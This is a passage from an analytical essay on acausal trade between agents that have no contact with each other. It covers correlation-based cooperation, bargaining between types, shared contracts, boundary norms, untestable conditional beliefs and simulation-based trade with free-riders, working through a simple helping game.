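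Oesterheld also argues that even a weak resemblance can justify cooperation if there are enough agents. If Alice's cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more to do so. This is a good argument in the letter game, where every C benefits everyone. In the helping game, each agent helps only one other. The ten million extra acts of help are spread over about a billion recipients, so Alice's expected gain from them is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, far less than the 1 she gives up.

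Oesterheld's calculation for perfectly matched agents also doesn't depend on the total number of agents. Suppose each agent can produce either a benefit of B for itself or G for each of k others. Cooperation is better for each agent when kG > B. Weak resemblance between agents is therefore enough to justify cooperation only when one act benefits many of them at once, for example because they share a value.

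Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what Alice does. Oesterheld expects few of them, because evolution would be unlikely to produce them. Opposition within a group is also limited, because if Bob always does the opposite of Alice and Carol always does the opposite of Bob, Carol matches Alice. If we score helping as 1 and refusing as 0, the average covariance between two members of a group of n (a measure of how much their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is −0.0025 for 101 agents. This limits only the average, so Alice could still tend to do the opposite of what most of the others do.

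### Bargaining between types

Agents who agree to cooperate still have to decide how much to give and to whom. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. There are n players, each in a separate universe. Each player has a type, as in Harsanyi's model, which here also covers its circumstances. A player of type t believes that any other player has type t′ with probability p(t′ | t). A strategy specifies what each type does. If u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ then produces for one of type t, the expected utility of type t is

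EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ(t′) p(t′ | t) u(t′, t).

The first term is what a player produces for itself, and it hardly matters when n is large. The rest is what the player expects from everyone else. The formula adds up the players' contributions, which would be wrong for a player who cares about average happiness across all universes.

We can put the helping game into this form with two types, Alice's and Bob's. Let b be the probability that Alice gives to another player being of Bob's type. If both types help, she expects to gain 3b − (1 − b) from each other player, compared with both refusing. The subtraction is there because players who share her values pay the cost too. Suppose that all of her own type choose as she does, but Bob's type responds with a gap of p − q. Helping then pays when

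3b(p − q) > 1 − b.

If the types are equally common, the threshold is the familiar one third. If nine players in ten are of Bob's type, a gap of 0.04 is enough. If only one player in five is of his type, even a perfect match is not enough.

The players also have to agree on how to weigh one another's interests. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no one can gain without someone else losing. Treutlein considers players who each maximise some weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The outcome is Pareto optimal if they all use the same positive weights, but not if two of them use different weights and every player can trade one utility off smoothly against another.

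For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have one unit of resources, and spending x on someone's goals produces √x for that person. The table shows the results under different weights.

| Weights | Share each spends on the other's goals | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only their own utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each counts their own utility double | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Both count the two equally | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
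| Both count Alice's utility double | Alice 0.2, Bob 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.89 |

They lose a little by using different weights, but they still get most of the gains. In the last row they agree on the weights and the outcome is Pareto optimal, yet Bob would have done better without any trade. The theorem requires common weights but doesn't specify which ones.

Oesterheld suggested scaling the utilities to have the same variance and then adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can make someone worse off. In his counterexample, one player can give up 1 to give the other 3, and the other can do nothing in return. The utilities already have equal variance, so maximising their sum requires the first player to give up 1 and get nothing back, which a rational player would refuse to do.

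Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution because he thinks distant agents looking for a simple rule with plausible axioms would probably find it too. Part of his evidence is that searches find more than ten times as many papers connecting models of actual bargaining with the Nash solution as with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits that this may only reflect which rule economists found first. It is also weak evidence about agents who don't know the economics literature.

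How much the players should trade depends on how common each type thinks the other is. With the same square-root returns, many players, and each type assigning the same probability to the other, the formula gives these results.

| Probability of the other type | Share of resources given | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% |

Armstrong called this fall a "double decrease". Alice gives less because she thinks Bob's type is rarer, and receives less because his type gives less for the same reason. Treutlein finds that gains shrink more slowly when returns are logarithmic. He also shows that a group of players can sometimes do better by leaving the general deal and making their own.

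The model takes the connection between the players' decisions as given. Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, introduced by Spohn, in which each act an agent might take has the highest expected utility given what the agent believes the other players will do if it takes that act. Any outcome that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. In the helping game, mutual help and mutual refusal are both dependency equilibria. Alice can therefore use the model to work out which deals suitable beliefs would support, but not whether she and Bob have those beliefs.

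### A small computation that both agents follow

Alice's and Bob's choices would be more directly connected if the same computation produced both. Nesov proposes that agents coordinate through *contracts*, which are programs that several agents allow to influence part of what they do. He calls a contract an *adjudicator* if it can itself examine a situation and make decisions. A contract can be much simpler than the agents who follow it, so Alice and Bob can each know all of it without knowing each other.

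This works because a computation has the same result wherever it runs. Nesov's example is that 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who adds the numbers or why. In the helping game, the procedure might go as follows.

1. Alice chooses a contract K whose general aims suit her, and commits to following it before she knows what it will decide.
2. K considers all the positions in which an agent might run it. Here, each follower can pay 1 to give another agent 3.
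3. Let f be the probability that the other agent follows K too. Compared with telling its followers to refuse, telling them to help changes each follower's expected payoff by 3f − 1. K therefore chooses "help" if f is above one third.
4. Alice does what K has decided, and so does Bob if he follows K.

If f is 0.6, each follower expects to gain 0.8. Applying K requires the costs and benefits, a way to work out what followers want, and an estimate of how common followers are. It doesn't require Bob's code, the history of his world, or knowledge of which Bob is involved. Bob's reasoning can be completely different from Alice's as long as he follows K, whereas the earlier calculation with kinds of Bob needed a measure of how closely his reasoning resembled hers.

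Alice must commit to following K's decision before she learns it. If she waited and then asked whether obeying it was worthwhile, she would be back to choosing on her own. Nesov therefore thinks agents should use their values to choose a contract, then follow it whatever it decides. He regards commitment races as failures to set up such contracts.

Laws and social norms play a similar role for people, controlling a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way. But people can tell one another what the law is. Nesov suggests that agents without contact could find shared contracts among the hypotheses they already use to predict the world, and give some influence to many contracts at once, but he doesn't describe how. Two agents who both favour short programs could still settle on different contracts, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

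Someone who discussed the idea with Nesov asked how Alice could know that a huge, messy agent will follow the contract rather than laugh at her for wasting resources on it. Agents that meet repeatedly can check what the other has agreed to, but here Alice has no opportunity to check. Nesov replied that Alice only has to follow the contract, and that the contract's job is to estimate how many agents follow it by considering the whole class of possible followers rather than one particular agent.

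This explains how K can decide without a model of Bob, but not why Alice should sign. If she doesn't sign, K's other followers still help, and she gives up nothing. She expects 3f₁ − 1 if she signs and 3f₀ if she doesn't, where f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities that Bob follows K in each case. Signing is better for her only if f₁ − f₀ is above one third, so the original condition now applies to her earlier decision about whether to sign. Alice still needs beliefs about who would follow K, though these may be easier to form than beliefs about what Bob's whole program does, because K is small and known.

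The questioner suggested a partial solution. Some agents that are too large to simulate were once small. A small agent could commit to a trade while others can still predict it, and keep the commitment after it grows. But it would be committing when it understands least, which is also what makes commitment races dangerous.

### Norms instead of single trades

Critch thinks trading with one partner at a time is inefficient. Alice would do better to work out what a wide range of agents could value or accept and act on that, so that many of them reward her at once. He expects the result to consist largely of general norms.

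To find such norms, an agent asks whether other agents who reflect on a proposed norm would support it, including those asking the same question about others. Critch compares this with Payor's lemma, in which an apparently circular argument ends after a few steps. The comparison is loose, because the lemma concerns proofs from shared axioms, and distant agents may not share premises about norms. Critch thinks moral philosophy is already a rough attempt at this kind of reasoning.

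Critch's main candidates are norms about boundaries, such as cell membranes, a person's skin, garden fences and national borders. Under these norms, agents should get consent before they cross a boundary. He expects far more agents to accept such norms than to accept a norm of copying each season's fashions, because living things depend on boundaries to exist. Alice needs hardly any information about Bob's world to apply them. Critch doesn't argue for these norms in detail or claim that every agent would discover or obey them.

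In *acausal normalcy*, a discussion of Critch's proposal, one reader asked why civilisations would settle on norms when each could write down its values as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. The reader added that most participants might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, whose values would be hard to guess. Someone replied that boundaries come first even in a merger, because the civilisations would have to check that no group could overthrow the merged function. That gives them a reason to think about boundaries, but it doesn't show that they would agree to respect them.

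In the helping game, a norm about boundaries doesn't require Alice or Bob to help, because refusing crosses no boundary. They would need a more demanding norm, such as "help when the other gains much more than you lose". To follow it, Alice would have to know what Bob wants, and she would again need a reason to think that he follows it too.

### Conditional beliefs that nothing tests

Alice needs a belief of the form "if I help, Bob will help". Soto argues that such a belief may have no correct value when the condition never comes true. Anyone with enough time could run Bob's program and see what it does. But if Alice's program refuses, "Alice helps" is mathematically false. Soto compares asking what Bob would do in that case with asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9, and no calculation can answer either question.

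A reasoner answers questions whose answers it doesn't know by using rules of thumb that have worked on questions with known answers. Those known answers test the rules thoroughly, so capable reasoners should come to agree about ordinary mathematics. Their conditional beliefs are tested much less thoroughly, because a reasoner considers many conditions and can check only its beliefs about the one that comes true.

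In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation. Using rules of thumb, she finds features of Bob's program that have accompanied bad reactions in the past, so she expects him to react badly and decides against it. Bob, meanwhile, thinks she may well commit and judges that he would respond by cooperating. Because she doesn't commit, they fail to cooperate, and neither of them gets evidence against their belief about how Bob would react. The same failure can therefore happen every time.

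A logical inductor has this problem when Alice always refuses, as described earlier. Soto also claims that greater intelligence might not remove it, because two reasoners with equally good records can still disagree about the untested cases. This claim is weaker when Bob's program takes Alice's code as input, since someone could then run the program on a changed version of her code and see the result. Agents in separate worlds don't receive each other's code, so they can't test their beliefs this way.

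Soto considers five remedies:

- Alice could think about how Bob's own rules of thumb would judge her commitment. This takes a lot of computation, because his program is as complex as hers, and his reaction is still a conditional question on which they may disagree.
- They could talk. But if Alice says "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob learns only that her program produced that sentence. His rules of thumb may not treat it as good evidence of what she would do after he said "coconut". Agents without contact can't talk in any case.
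- They could adopt a rule based on proofs, but each would first have to predict the results of adopting it.
- They could try to avoid conditional beliefs altogether, but at least one of them would still have to choose while uncertain about the other.
- They could explore by occasionally choosing at random. If Alice helps once and finds that Bob helps in return, they can build on it. A random refusal could also end cooperation that was working.

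Exploration helps least in this case because it depends on finding out how the other agent responded, and Alice never observes Bob's actions.

In related work, partly developed with Treutlein, Soto suggests pooling the agents' rules of thumb. The agents would test both sets on the same mathematical questions and keep the rules that predict best, or combine all their traders in a single logical inductor. They would then have to trust that rules that do well on testable questions also do well on untestable ones. To pool their rules without contact, each agent would have to reconstruct the other's.

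Soto is still mildly optimistic, because some conditional beliefs, such as the belief that a near-copy will do the same as oneself, are so useful that nearly every capable reasoner should have them. Relying on intuition, Soto estimates a chance of about 20% that superintelligences whose only aim is to coordinate would fail for this reason. However, the number of possible interactions between programs grows exponentially with their complexity, while the number of tested cases may not. The objection is therefore most serious for agents who are unlike each other, who also have the most to gain from trade.

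### Sampling and free-riding

Alice could get some evidence about distant agents by simulating whole civilisations and seeing what they do. In his 2026 post *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that a world like ours would be a natural one to simulate. It seems close to the point where a civilisation can commit itself to deals, so a simulation would show who ends up with power and what they want.

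One commenter objected that there are too many civilisations for any of them to simulate all the others, so each can only simulate a sample and trade on the basis of statistics. Others can then benefit without giving anything in return, and if enough of them do, the trade may collapse. The commenter also thought that nobody should be very confident that acausal trade happens while every known decision theory has serious problems. One reply was that acausal trade only requires some powerful agents to follow a decision theory that recommends it, and that simulations can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to trade.

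The reply to the sampling objection was that the number of civilisations running simulations grows with the total number of civilisations. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each appears in a million simulations on average, however many civilisations there are. Each could then adopt a policy of rewarding a simulated civilisation only if it sees that civilisation reward the ones it simulates in turn. A free-rider would get nothing, because every civilisation able to reward it would have seen it refuse to reward others.

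This works against free-riders as long as rewards go only to civilisations that the giver has simulated. But the trades would rarely be mutual. If a trillion civilisations each simulate a million others at random, each civilisation in Alice's sample has a one in a million chance of having simulated her. She can expect about one mutual pair in her sample, and otherwise has to rely on civilisations she hasn't simulated to reward her for helping others.

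Alice must then judge whether each civilisation deserves a reward. As in the games between three programs, if Bob refuses to reward Carol, he may be punishing her for an earlier refusal. To find out, Alice has to look at Bob's simulation of Carol, and perhaps at the simulations nested inside it, with each layer containing a civilisation.

The respondent also suggested that when a simulated Bob runs his own simulations, Alice could put her world into them, so that he has to deal with her. But she can do this only to the Bob in her simulation. The respondent didn't explain how this would get the real Bob to do anything for her, and left open whether civilisations would ever arrive at the arrangement described in the reply.

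Oesterheld's account doesn't require this checking. An agent whose choice is evidence about many others' choices can't expect to free-ride, because its refusal to cooperate is evidence that they refuse too. Agents whose choices are unrelated to its own do no harm in the letter game, because an agent that sends C gives up the same amount however many of them benefit.

They do matter when help goes to one recipient at a time. Suppose only a share c of all agents choose as Alice does, and every helper picks a recipient at random. Her helping then raises what she expects to receive by 3c, so she gains overall only if c is above one third. For illustration, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are unrelated to us in this respect. Alice would then give up 1 and expect to receive 0.0003 in return. She would do better only if she and others like her directed their help to kinds of agent that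 cooperate, or if she produced something that a great many agents value at once.
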